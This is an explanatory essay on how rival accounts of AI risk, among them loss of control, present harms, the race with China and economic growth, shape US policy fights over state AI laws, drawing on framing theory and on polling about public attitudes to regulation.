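# How competing accounts of AI risk shape public opinion and policy without an electoral mandate

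## The competing accounts of AI risk and who puts them forward

Governments decide how to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) based partly on what officials and voters believe the technology will do. Researchers, AI companies, advocacy groups and donors try to change those beliefs. Voters did not elect any of them to decide AI policy, yet their claims about what could go wrong, and who is to blame, recur in bills, executive orders and letters to Congress. These groups disagree as much about what the danger is as about how to address it. One camp fears that AI systems will escape human control, while another thinks the main danger is regulation. In the United States, most of the camps have joined the same dispute since 2025, over whether states may pass their own AI laws.

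### The dispute over state AI laws

A valid federal statute takes priority over state law, which lawyers call preemption. The National Constitution Center explains that Congress can even bar states from regulating certain topics at all, so long as the Constitution authorizes it to act. A president cannot preempt state law by order. After President Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025, the law firm Reed Smith advised companies that those laws stay in force until courts block them or Congress passes a preemptive statute. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) looked at technologies from aviation to genetically modified food and found that Congress has rarely preempted state rules on a new technology without writing a federal rule in their place. Much of the argument is therefore about what the federal rule would contain.

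In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz championed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). On December 11 Trump then signed Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He told the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband grants from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a statute. Under the proposal, states could keep enforcing general laws that protect children and consumers but "should not be permitted to regulate AI development," according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip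 California and other states of AI regulation* (2026).

The leading bill in the House is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan instead proposed a "floor" that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). At the start of December 2026, Congress had not passed a preemption law.

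The camps describe preemption in very different terms. Trump wrote in his order that the country is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that American companies must be free of cumbersome regulation to win it. Technology companies talk more about compliance. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, complained at a December 2026 panel about states that demand age checks while restricting the personal data a company would need to make them, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Thirty-six attorneys general from both parties told Congress in November 2025 that a federal ban would make it harder for states to deal with scams, deepfakes and rent-setting by algorithm, according to the National Association of Attorneys General. Signatories to a coalition letter that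 Transparency International U.S. (2025) published a week later warned that preemption would strip protection from employees who report catastrophic dangers, including loss of control over AI.

### Narratives, frames and routes to policy

Each camp offers a narrative, an account of AI that includes a danger or promise, a cause, someone responsible and a remedy. In Trump's order, the danger is that America may lose a race, the cause is a patchwork of fifty regulatory regimes, state legislators are responsible, and the remedy is one "minimally burdensome" national standard.

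A frame is narrower. It is a way of presenting an issue that gives some considerations more weight than others. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which the state rewrote in May 2026, would have made developers assess the risk of racial, gender and political bias in systems that help decide who gets a job or a home. A supporter can present this as protection for applicants. Trump's order presented it as a law that may force AI models to produce false results. A listener who thinks first of a rejected tenant will weigh the same law differently from one who thinks first of a machine that gives wrong answers.

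Salience is how important people think an issue is compared with other issues, as distinct from what they think about it. An electoral mandate is authority to pursue a policy, claimed on the ground that voters chose that policy in an election. Salience is easily mistaken for a mandate, and the midterm elections of November 2026, in which Democrats won both chambers of Congress, are an example. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidates, and they write that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy. The poll is decent evidence of salience but weak evidence of a mandate for any particular law, since a voter angry about a nearby data center and a voter afraid of human extinction could have given the same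 answer. Lau and colleagues add that the shape of the coming effort is unclear.

Holding office does not amount to a mandate on AI either. Trump signed his executive order five months after all but one of the voting senators rejected a moratorium on state AI laws.

Someone who wants a particular AI policy can pursue it by holding office, by bargaining with people who do, or by changing what voters and officials believe. Bargaining depends on money and access. In March 2026, for example, AI companies under pressure from the White House over electricity prices signed pledges to build their own power plants. In Connecticut, the tech trade group CCIA opposed a broad AI bill at a committee hearing and then asked the governor in a letter to veto it, but he signed it. Donors also pay for persuasion, for example by funding advertising through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on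 elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

One actor may use all three routes. The White House holds office, and Trump used that power to issue the order. It also bargained. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February 2026 White House staff wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that they were "categorically opposed" to an AI safety bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Meanwhile David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, told the public on social media that state laws endanger America's lead. This overlap makes influence hard to study, because if a legislature changes course after a publicity campaign and a round of donations, the timing alone doesn't show which of them moved it.

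### Five accounts of AI

Most of the public argument draws on five accounts, and people combine them freely.

Those who fear loss of control expect developers to build systems too capable for humans to direct. They warn of existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and they hold responsibility to lie with the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Many AI scientists signed public statements in 2023 that gave versions of this warning. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an advocacy group and think tank founded in 2014, has campaigned on extreme risks for longer. Senator Bernie Sanders also holds this view. In September 2026, he announced legislation to permanently ban superintelligence, roughly AI that far exceeds human ability, and renewed his demand for a pause on advanced development.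 He is the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

Milder remedies include published safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. California enacted a law of this kind, SB 53, in 2025. It is meant to prevent "catastrophic risk," which the statute defines, according to The New Republic, as serious injury to more than 50 people or damages of $1 billion. That threshold is far below extinction, so a legislator can vote for such a law without believing that extinction is likely.

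The present-harms account concerns what AI already does to people: biased decisions, lost jobs, fraud, and chatbots that harm children. State attorneys general and civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) hold this view. *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025), by Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier, adds household energy, creators' copyright, and new kinds of psychosis to the list. Most of the remedies are familiar from consumer law. Texas, a Republican-led state, now requires government agencies and health care providers to disclose when they use AI to deal with consumers, and it prohibits developing AI that encourages suicide, according to the Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026).

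Some who hold this account want less talk of extinction. In *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), the FrameWorks Institute, which studies how to communicate about social issues, advises advocates to define AI as a computer process that finds patterns in massive amounts of data, then add that it has no human awareness. The advice is partly meant to push existential fears into the background so that people attend to bias and to the humans who build the systems. FrameWorks treats those fears as a misconception, but its research concerns how listeners respond to a definition, and a definition may calm people whether or not they had reason to worry.

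In the race account, the danger is that a rival country, in practice China, overtakes the United States. People who share this fear disagree about much of what the government should do. Trump's order is the plainest official statement of the account, though he named only "adversaries," and his remedy is to remove domestic rules. Many members of Congress want instead to deny China advanced chips. Lau and colleagues report that both Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, support putting chip restrictions into the annual defense bill. Yet the administration had agreed in December 2025 to let the chipmaker Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.

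In the next account, AI promises growth and abundance, and regulation endangers them. Companies and their trade groups take this view, and Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, similarly argues that a patchwork of state laws could disrupt innovation at a critical time, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). CCIA's chief economist estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including some $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. That estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

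Fu and Phillips-Robins judged in September 2025 that the feared chaos from a patchwork of state AI laws had not arrived. Forty-one states had passed 107 AI laws in 2024, but most dealt with narrow matters such as sexual deepfakes or political advertising, and only Colorado had placed extensive duties on developers. CCIA counts 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, out of 1,134 bills. The two tallies come from different bodies and may not be comparable, and neither measures whether the laws conflict. The evidence since then is mixed, as Connecticut has passed its broad law and Colorado has softened its own.

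People who regard AI as ordinary or overhyped doubt the other accounts' shared premise that it is about to transform or destroy society. The best-known academic advocates of this view, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, call AI a "normal technology" whose effects will spread slowly and which existing institutions can manage. In this view, exaggeration is itself part of the danger, because officials who believe it may pass drastic rules against remote events or buy products that do not work. Proponents usually favor regulating particular uses of AI. FrameWorks also describes AI as ordinary or overhyped but wants stronger regulation of the industry, so this account too can support more than one policy.

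### Divisions among experts, parties and companies

Experts disagree with one another about the basic facts, so these accounts can't be sorted into experts on one side and companies on the other. Anthony Aguirre of FLI argues in a study that superintelligent agents would absorb power rather than grant it to their makers, which is close to the belief that FrameWorks' researchers advise advocates to dispel. Fu and Phillips-Robins, who write for the Carnegie Endowment, take neither position. They think universal preemption is unnecessary for now, but that federal rules make the most sense for the development of large models.

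Positions on AI risk do not follow party lines either. Fiefia, whose bill the White House opposed, later unseated a sitting Republican state senator with 69.5% of the primary vote. He joined 203 state lawmakers from 42 states in a letter against a three-year freeze on state AI laws. But at the December panel he said that Washington should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. Those who worry about catastrophe can accept a federal law if it is strong enough. When Obernolte and Trahan released a draft in June 2026 that would preempt state laws for three years, one safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

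The heads of the leading AI companies have told the public different things. In April 2026, after an arson attack on his home, Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives." Axios' *AI backlash grows as industry splits on how to tell its story* compared his message with those of two rivals. Altman likened AI to the "ring of power" but also to electricity and the internet, and stressed the benefits if society gets it right. Dario Amodei of Anthropic emphasized risk, strict guardrails and worst cases, and some critics replied that his company's more dramatic claims rest on limited evidence. Sundar Pichai of Google described AI as an extension of existing products that people are gradually adopting in daily life.

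None of the three keeps to a single account for long. Later that month, in *Our principles* (2026), Altman predicted widespread flourishing but warned that a small group might come to hold power over the future. TechRadar noted that he now made only passing mention of artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities), once his company's stated goal. Pichai has also departed from his calm message. He told the BBC in late 2025 that "we will have to work through societal disruption," according to Fortune (2025). On *60 Minutes* he used the race account, saying that America must take the lead "boldly and responsibly," as quoted in Business Today's *Sundar Pichai's AI warning* (2026). Commercial interest or sincere belief could explain any of these messages, and people outside the companies cannot determine which from public statements alone.

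Advocacy groups adjust their message too. When the White House published its framework in March 2026, Michael Kleinman, FLI's head of US policy, spoke mainly of families, children and jobs, though he might have been expected to focus on extinction. His response, which Jones (2026) published for the group in *Statement*, contains only one phrase about the threat that AI will "replace humans wholesale."

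## How a story about risk could change policy

An advocacy group, a company or a president can tell a story about AI for years without changing a law. Suppose a group wants its state to license the developers of frontier AI, and publishes a warning that unlicensed systems could escape human control. For the warning to lead to a licensing law through public opinion, voters have to hear it, believe it, and weigh the danger against other things they care about. Some of them then have to act on it, perhaps by writing to a legislator or changing their vote. Officials have to notice, and enough of them have to agree on a bill and pass it.

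Any of these steps can fail. Many voters will never come across the warning, and others will distrust the group behind it or find the danger far-fetched. A voter who believes the warning may still care more about her rent. One who cares a great deal may do nothing, because a single letter seems pointless and the candidates on her ballot don't differ on licensing. If voters do act, officials may misread what they want, as they easily could with the November 2026 exit poll that grouped AI and data centers together. Even a bill that starts well can fail at the last step, as Doug Fiefia's AI safety bill did in Utah.

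If each of the six steps had a 70% chance of succeeding once the step before it had succeeded, the warning would lead to a law only about 12% of the time (0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12). These figures are invented, but they show why evidence about one step is poor evidence about the whole sequence. For example, an experiment in which people change their minds after reading a text doesn't show whether legislators would notice.

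Policy can also shape public opinion. A president who has already decided to fight state AI laws, for example, has a reason to tell voters about a race with China, and doing so may make them fear China more.

### Frames and weights

Framing mostly affects how much weight people give to a danger. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, described framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more prominent in a text to promote a particular definition of a problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgment or a remedy. His example was American foreign news during the Cold War, which presented certain civil wars as problems, blamed communist rebels, condemned them as atheistic aggressors and recommended US support for the other side. A text that does all four comes close to a full narrative, but many frames do only some of them.

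What a communicator leaves out can matter as much as what she includes. In Entman's account of the debate before the 1991 Gulf War, American leaders argued over whether to attack Iraq at once or try sanctions first, and tacitly agreed not to argue for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. Journalists did not treat negotiation as newsworthy. Few people came to support it, so leaders felt no pressure to consider it.

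However, finding a frame in a text isn't enough alone to show that it influenced readers. Entman observed that a point made once in an obscure passage can stand out to readers whose beliefs it fits, and that readers' beliefs can also lead them to miss a heavily stressed idea.

In 2007 the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman used a simple formula to explain how a frame could change an opinion:

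A = Σ v·w

A is a person's attitude toward a policy, v is how good or bad she thinks the policy is on one consideration, and w is the weight she gives that consideration. The weights add up to 1, and a positive total means support. A hypothetical voter thinks the licensing law would do a lot for safety (+0.8) but would hurt economic growth (−0.6) and weaken the country against China (−0.5). A candidate then persuades her to think of AI as a race.

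| Consideration | Value (v) | Weight before | v·w before | Weight after | v·w after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | +0.8 | 0.5 | +0.40 | 0.3 | +0.24 |
| Growth | −0.6 | 0.3 | −0.18 | 0.3 | −0.18 |
| Rivalry with China | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.10 | 0.4 | −0.20 |
| Attitude (A) | | 1.0 | +0.12 | 1.0 | −0.14 |

She moves from mild support to mild opposition without changing her beliefs about the law's effects. To move her as far by changing only her beliefs about safety, the candidate would have had to lower her estimate of the law's safety value from 0.8 to 0.28.

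She was easy to move because she started close to indifference. A second voter who shares her views but expects no harm to growth would go from +0.30 to +0.04 under the same change of weights and would still support the law.

Chong and Druckman were especially interested in how people respond to opposing frames. If a supporter of the law reminds the first voter about loss of control and moves her weights halfway back, to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, her attitude becomes −0.01, which is practically indifferent. In their account, the outcome depends on how strong each frame seems to the listener as well as how often she hears it.

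People don't think in such numbers, and a real speech about China would probably change some beliefs about the law as well as the weights. A survey that records only support or opposition can't separate the two changes. The total also leaves out salience. An opponent at −0.14 who ranks AI below a dozen other issues is unlikely to write to anyone about the law.

Some of this can fairly be called manipulation, but not all of it. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, 72% of subjects chose a disease program described as saving 200 of 600 people, but 22% chose the same program when it was described as letting 400 die. The two descriptions are equivalent, so the difference in choices is hard to defend. Rivalry with China, however, is a separate consideration from safety, and a voter who had neglected it may be right to give it more weight. Druckman (2001) reviewed the research and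 concluded that, apart from isolated cases, citizens use frames competently and with good reasons.

### Expert networks

Officials can also write a rule before most voters have formed a view. When officials don't understand a technical problem, they ask people who seem to understand it. Haas (1992) called networks of such people "epistemic communities" in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on expert influence. Their members have recognized expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. They share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. Members of an industry lobby also share a policy project, but they need not agree on what counts as evidence.

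In Haas's account, officials seek advice when they are uncertain. Experts describe how some process works and what would probably follow from acting on it. An official who accepts this description may then use it to work out her own interests. If the experts or their allies also gain power in ministries and international secretariats, their view can become routine in those institutions. Such a network needs no public campaign, so it can skip most of the steps that the licensing group had to complete.

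The European Union's AI Act of 2024 may be an example of a story about risk changing policy. *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* (Boine, 2026) recounts that officials first drafted the act with scandals in mind, such as an Amazon hiring tool that marked down résumés containing the word "women's." In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which fit none of the draft's categories. Negotiators had little time and little evidence of harm from general-purpose systems.

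According to Boine, they turned to people who feared loss of control and believed in scaling laws, the finding that language models improve predictably with more data, parameters and computing power. These advisers reasoned that more computation makes models more capable and therefore riskier, so they proposed computation as the trigger for extra duties. Under the final act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer.

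This closely matches what Haas described, including a rule that reflects the experts' causal belief. But Boine does not name the advisers or cite records of the consultations, so it's hard to tell how much influence the advisers had. Negotiators facing a deadline may have wanted a number they could measure and write into law. Companion chatbots usually run on models well below the threshold, so the strictest duties may not apply to them, even though Boine connects one such chatbot to the suicide of a 14-year-old.

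Haas conceded that the influence of these expert networks still depends heavily on the distribution of power. As a limiting case, he cited a study of the economic settlement after the Second World War, where experts could agree only in areas "removed from the political whirl." Preemption of state AI laws is not such an area. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that most research on these networks covers groups of scientists and single cases, which makes it a weak guide to how often experts get their way.

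### Threats to survival

Some speakers go beyond emphasizing one consideration and say that survival is at stake and normal procedure is too slow. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde call this securitization in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains that they focused less on threats themselves than on how people construct an issue as an urgent matter of life and death. The issue can be military, environmental, economic, societal or political.

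Securitization theory treats securitization as a speech act, an utterance that does something, such as making a promise or naming a ship. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* describes a decision-maker trying to convince an audience to lift an issue above politics. If the audience agrees, measures it would normally refuse become possible. If it doesn't, the speaker has only attempted securitization. Success mainly affects the last step towards a law, because legislators who accept that there is an emergency may cut hearings short or grant powers they would usually debate for months.

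The loss-of-control account concerns the survival of humanity and the race account concerns the security of a nation, so both lend themselves to securitization. Calling either an example of securitization does not imply that it is exaggerated, since people can use emergency language about real emergencies.

Emergency language often supports new government powers, but many speakers who describe AI as a race use it to argue against rules. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this argument the "Regulation Sacrifice." He quotes OpenAI's warning, in a March 2025 submission to the federal government, of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030." Proponents of the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws likewise warned that America would lose the race without it. The Senate nonetheless rejected the moratorium almost unanimously, though senators may well have believed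 in the race and objected only to the moratorium as a response.

Abiri argues that deregulation would not keep America ahead of China, partly because leads in AI vanish quickly. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems had shrunk from nine to two percent in thirteen months. He is disputing a value in the formula, not the weight that readers give to China. If the invented voter came to think that licensing made no difference to the rivalry, her −0.5 would become 0 and her attitude would be +0.06, so she would support the law again even with the race still foremost in her mind.

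### Shaping what people want

The voters discussed so far had views about AI that someone tried to change. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), the sociologist Steven Lukes was interested in people who never form a grievance. He distinguished three dimensions of power: winning an open dispute, keeping an issue off the agenda so that no dispute takes place, and shaping what other people want so that they accept their situation as natural or even good. In the third case, a tenant rejected by a scoring system might regard automated decisions as an unavoidable part of progress and never think to complain.

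Someone who stays silent might be content for good reasons or because power has shaped what she wants, and an observer can't tell which from her silence alone. Lukes therefore looked for evidence of what people would want if the power were absent, drawing on Matthew Crenson's study of two neighboring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago passed an air pollution law in 1949, while Gary, where U.S. Steel dominated the town, waited until 1962. The company had said little in public about the issue. The comparison is suggestive because the cities were so alike in other ways.

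A similar comparison would be difficult for AI because the same national media and products reach every state. Critics can accuse AI companies of using this kind of power to teach people, through marketing, to want faster AI, and the companies can accuse activists of using it to teach people to fear AI. Neither accusation deserves much weight without evidence of what the public would otherwise have wanted.

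### AlphaGo and the "Sputnik moment"

Boine makes a larger claim about the rivalry between the United States and China, calling stories "central drivers" of AI policy across borders. Her main example begins in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go by four games to one. More than 200 million people watched. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen, while Chinese censors banned live coverage. Two months later China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

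Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who once ran Google China, called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment," after the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 spurred the American space program. A *Wired* article of October 2018 cited Lee and announced an "AI Cold War." In March 2021 a commission created by Congress and chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief, wrote that a computer's victory at Go had "shocked other nations into action" and recommended large federal investment in chipmaking. In 2022 Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which included $52 billion in subsidies for chip manufacturers. Congress also authorized up to $2 billion a year in military aid to Taiwan, where one company makes most of the world's advanced chips.

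Boine argues that the Cold War story made containment seem natural and cooperation seem naive. She adds that American policies probably pushed China to race harder, which helped make the story true.

Her sequence of events is clear, but it doesn't establish that one event caused another. She relies on Lee for the claim that the Go matches influenced the Chinese plan. She also reports facts that count against his claim. The plan never mentions the United States, and Canada had published its own AI strategy in March 2017, before the Wuzhen match. Many governments may have been reacting to the same advances in machine learning. Even if AlphaGo did influence Chinese officials, it may have done so as evidence of what the software could do, whether or not anyone compared it to Sputnik.

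The American half of the argument has similar problems. Boine notes that a leaked White House presentation referred to China grabbing the "commanding heights" of information, a phrase that also appears in the Chinese plan. But Lenin used the phrase in the 1920s and it has long been common in English, so the match is weak evidence of borrowing. The commission wrote that Go had not inspired the same response in the United States, which is compatible with Boine's view because Americans could have reacted to the story about China rather than to the game. But it also wrote that the two countries were not in parallel lanes the way the Soviets and Americans had been in the space race.

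Its case for chip subsidies was largely that dependence on Taiwan exposed the economy and the military to hostile governments and natural disasters. Congress would have worried about that even without AlphaGo's victories. A global chip shortage was holding up car production in 2021, and new factories were expected to bring jobs to members' districts. The United States had also been arming Taiwan for decades.

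Boine does show that people who wanted these policies had a Cold War story at hand and used it. The story may have won them allies or made the policies harsher. Early drafts of the Chinese plan would help settle the first half of her argument, because if drafts from before March 2016 already contained the 2030 goal, AlphaGo did not inspire it.

Haas and his colleagues compared countries where an expert network was active with countries where it was not, and a similar comparison can help test the American half of Boine's argument. The European Union, which she describes as more inclined to cooperation than to rivalry, passed its own chips act in 2023. It seems a government can subsidize chip factories without believing in a cold war. Her argument is stronger for the export controls on advanced chips that Washington imposed on China in October 2022, although officials who feared military uses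 of AI had a reason to impose those controls even if AlphaGo had not influenced them.

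## What surveys show about public belief and preferred policies

Most Americans think the government should do more to regulate AI. In a University of Southern California poll of 2,980 Americans in October 2026, 76% said the government was doing too little, according to *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026). The figure was 86% among Democrats, 68% among Republicans and 73% among people who use AI every day. In a University of Pennsylvania poll of 1,320 adults in June and July of the same year, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 22% said about the right amount and 8% said too much, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

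It is harder to say which rules people want, how firmly they want them and what they would give up to get them.

### Expectations and fears

Americans are pessimistic about AI, but the share who say so depends partly on the answers a poll offers. In an October 2026 poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. When the Annenberg center asked what impact AI would have on the United States over the next ten years, 39% expected a negative impact, 18% a positive one, and 35% chose a third option, equally positive and negative. The two questions differ in other ways, but many people with mixed feelings probably choose the negative answer when a poll offers only two.

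In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, and 33% a high risk of human extinction. A third is a lot for such a drastic claim, but the pollsters didn't define "high", and someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could reasonably call that high. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of 2,140 adults surveyed in late September said AI was developing too quickly, while 8% said too slowly.

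AI experts are more optimistic about AI than the public. Using surveys from 2024, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) found that 47% of experts but only 11% of the public were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life. Fifty-six percent of the public were extremely or very concerned about AI eliminating jobs, compared with 25% of experts. Experts may be more optimistic because they understand the technology better, or because they have more to gain, since 76% of them expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. But 55% of each group were highly worried about bias, and in both groups more people feared too little regulation than too much.

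### Whom people trust

Many people who want AI regulated doubt that the government can do it effectively. In Pew's 2024 surveys, 62% of the public had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or none in companies to develop it responsibly. In the University of Southern California's poll, 71% did not trust big technology companies at all to serve society's interests when they develop data centers, and 59% said the same of the national government.

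Some of this distrust depends on who is president. In 2024, when Joe Biden was in office, Pew found that 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI. Pew surveyed people again in the first half of 2025, after Trump had taken office, for *How People Around the World View AI*. IT-Online reported that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats in that survey trusted their government to regulate AI effectively. The two surveys' wording was not identical, but that is unlikely to explain why Republicans became the more trusting party.

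Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an October poll in which people picked the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and industry, who would not be elected, came first with 48%, ahead of a new federal agency (33%) and AI companies (21%).

### Bans, guardrails and their alternatives

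The AI Policy Institute favors regulating advanced AI, though it describes its research as independent. On June 10 and 11, 2026, it surveyed 1,007 likely voters recruited from opt-in web panels. It asked several questions about whether companies should be free to build more powerful AI, and it published the wording of each survey question in *AI Toplines* (2026).

| What voters had to decide | Stricter option | Looser option | Not sure |
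|---|---|---|---|
| Agree or disagree that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| Mandatory guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| A temporary ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| A temporary ban on more powerful AI or mandatory guardrails | 21% | 66% | 13% |

Voter support for a ban was 63% when the alternative was no regulation and 21% when a milder option was available, although the institute described the ban in almost the same words both times. Advocates and opponents of a ban could therefore each truthfully cite a figure that favors their position. Most of those who chose the ban over no regulation apparently did so because they wanted something milder and weren't offered it. Support for keeping new data centers out of the voter's community fell less, from 57% when the alternative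 was data centers without AI rules to 38% when the alternative included guardrails.

These voters were not being inconsistent, because a choice between a ban and nothing is different from a choice between a ban and guardrails. The two descriptions of Kahneman and Tversky's disease program, by contrast, were equivalent.

The institute's report on the survey, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), stresses that support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions. The questions covered different policies as well as using different wordings, so the range does not measure the effect of wording alone. Support was lowest, at 59%, for letting government experts test AI models before release, while 71% supported a bill that would require companies to conduct safety tests. Both questions mentioned the objections that the government might gain too much power and that American AI might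 slow down. Democrats account for much of the difference, since 56% of them supported government testing and 72% supported the bill. They may have been reluctant to have Trump's administration do the testing.

The institute says it paired most options with their strongest objection. But the question behind its 78% figure includes no downside of guardrails and describes them as a way to stop AI from helping to create bioweapons or evading human control. To measure how an objection changes answers, a pollster would have to show it to only a random half of the sample. The institute mentions split samples in its methods, but its published results include no separate sample sizes for these questions.

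Supporters and opponents of preemption can both accurately claim a majority from the same survey answers. Half of voters said states should be allowed to regulate AI until Congress passes federal legislation, 20% would let states set their own rules, and 16% would not let states regulate AI at all. The institute adds the 20% to the half and concludes that 70% want states to keep some authority. A supporter of preemption could instead add the 16% to the half and say that 66% would let a federal law take over.

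### Agreement bias

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them, because agreeing is polite or easy, or because the statement makes them think of reasons to support it. The institute's highest figures come from questions open to this bias. Eighty-six percent agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch." Eighty-four percent agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed. The second statement combines a belief with a policy, so a voter who doubts the danger but wants Congress to look into it may well agree.

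A pollster can check for agreement bias by giving half the sample the opposite statement. If 84% of one half agreed that the risk is serious and 40% of the other half agreed that people exaggerate it, at least 24% of voters would agree with whichever statement they saw. The institute published no such check. But only 7% disagreed with its statement about losing control, so agreement would probably stay above half even after a fairly large correction.

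### Safety against the race with China

In a Change Research poll of 2,702 registered voters, conducted April 3 to 7, 2026, a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if that meant potentially ceding America's lead in AI to China, according to Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. The firm had found a similar majority among 2,299 voters in March 2025, when it asked about rules that would make American companies less competitive globally. In its February 2026 poll of 1,741 voters, 70% thought AI would make their lives somewhat or very different within five years, and more expected the change to be negative (43%) than positive (25%).

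A majority of voters polled in March 2025 wanted the United States to keep its lead in AI and slow China's development of it. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 71% prioritized keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage, while 17% prioritized giving developers the freedom to innovate.

A single forced-choice question can't show whether voters who prefer stricter rules care more about safety than about the rivalry with China, or simply doubt that the rules would end America's lead. Change Research described the loss of that lead as only a possibility, which makes stricter rules look less risky to anyone who thinks China is far behind.

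### A choice between invented policies

In a conjoint experiment, researchers show people pairs of invented policies whose features vary at random and ask which policy they prefer. Suppose half the policies give power to the government and half to companies. Their other features are random, so if people choose the government versions more often, they must on average prefer government control.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports such an experiment, conducted in December 2025 with 14,239 people in seven countries. Each person made nine choices, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. The proposed regulations aimed either to protect people from AI harms or to promote AI innovation. Either government authorities or technology firms would develop them, at the national or international level.

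Safety had the largest effect. People chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44% of the time, a gap of 12 percentage points. This gap understates the preference for safety, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of the pairs. When the aims differed, people chose the safety proposal about 61% of the time ((0.56 − 0.43 × 0.5) / 0.57 ≈ 0.61). The average preferences for government over companies and for international over national rules were about a quarter as strong and varied by country.

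| Country | Safety or innovation | Government or companies | International or national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Companies, slightly | International |
| China | No clear preference | Government | National |
| Germany | Safety | Government | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
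| United Kingdom | Safety | Government | International |
| United States | Safety | Government | No clear preference |

The preference for safety looks far larger in an ordinary poll. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a May 2026 Fox News poll that asked 1,002 registered voters which kind of regulation should have priority; 80% chose protecting the public interest and 19% promoting innovation. The Fox question offered only that one contrast. In the experiment, a person who cared about safety might still pick the other proposal because of who would run it, and anyone clicking at random pulled the result towards 50%.

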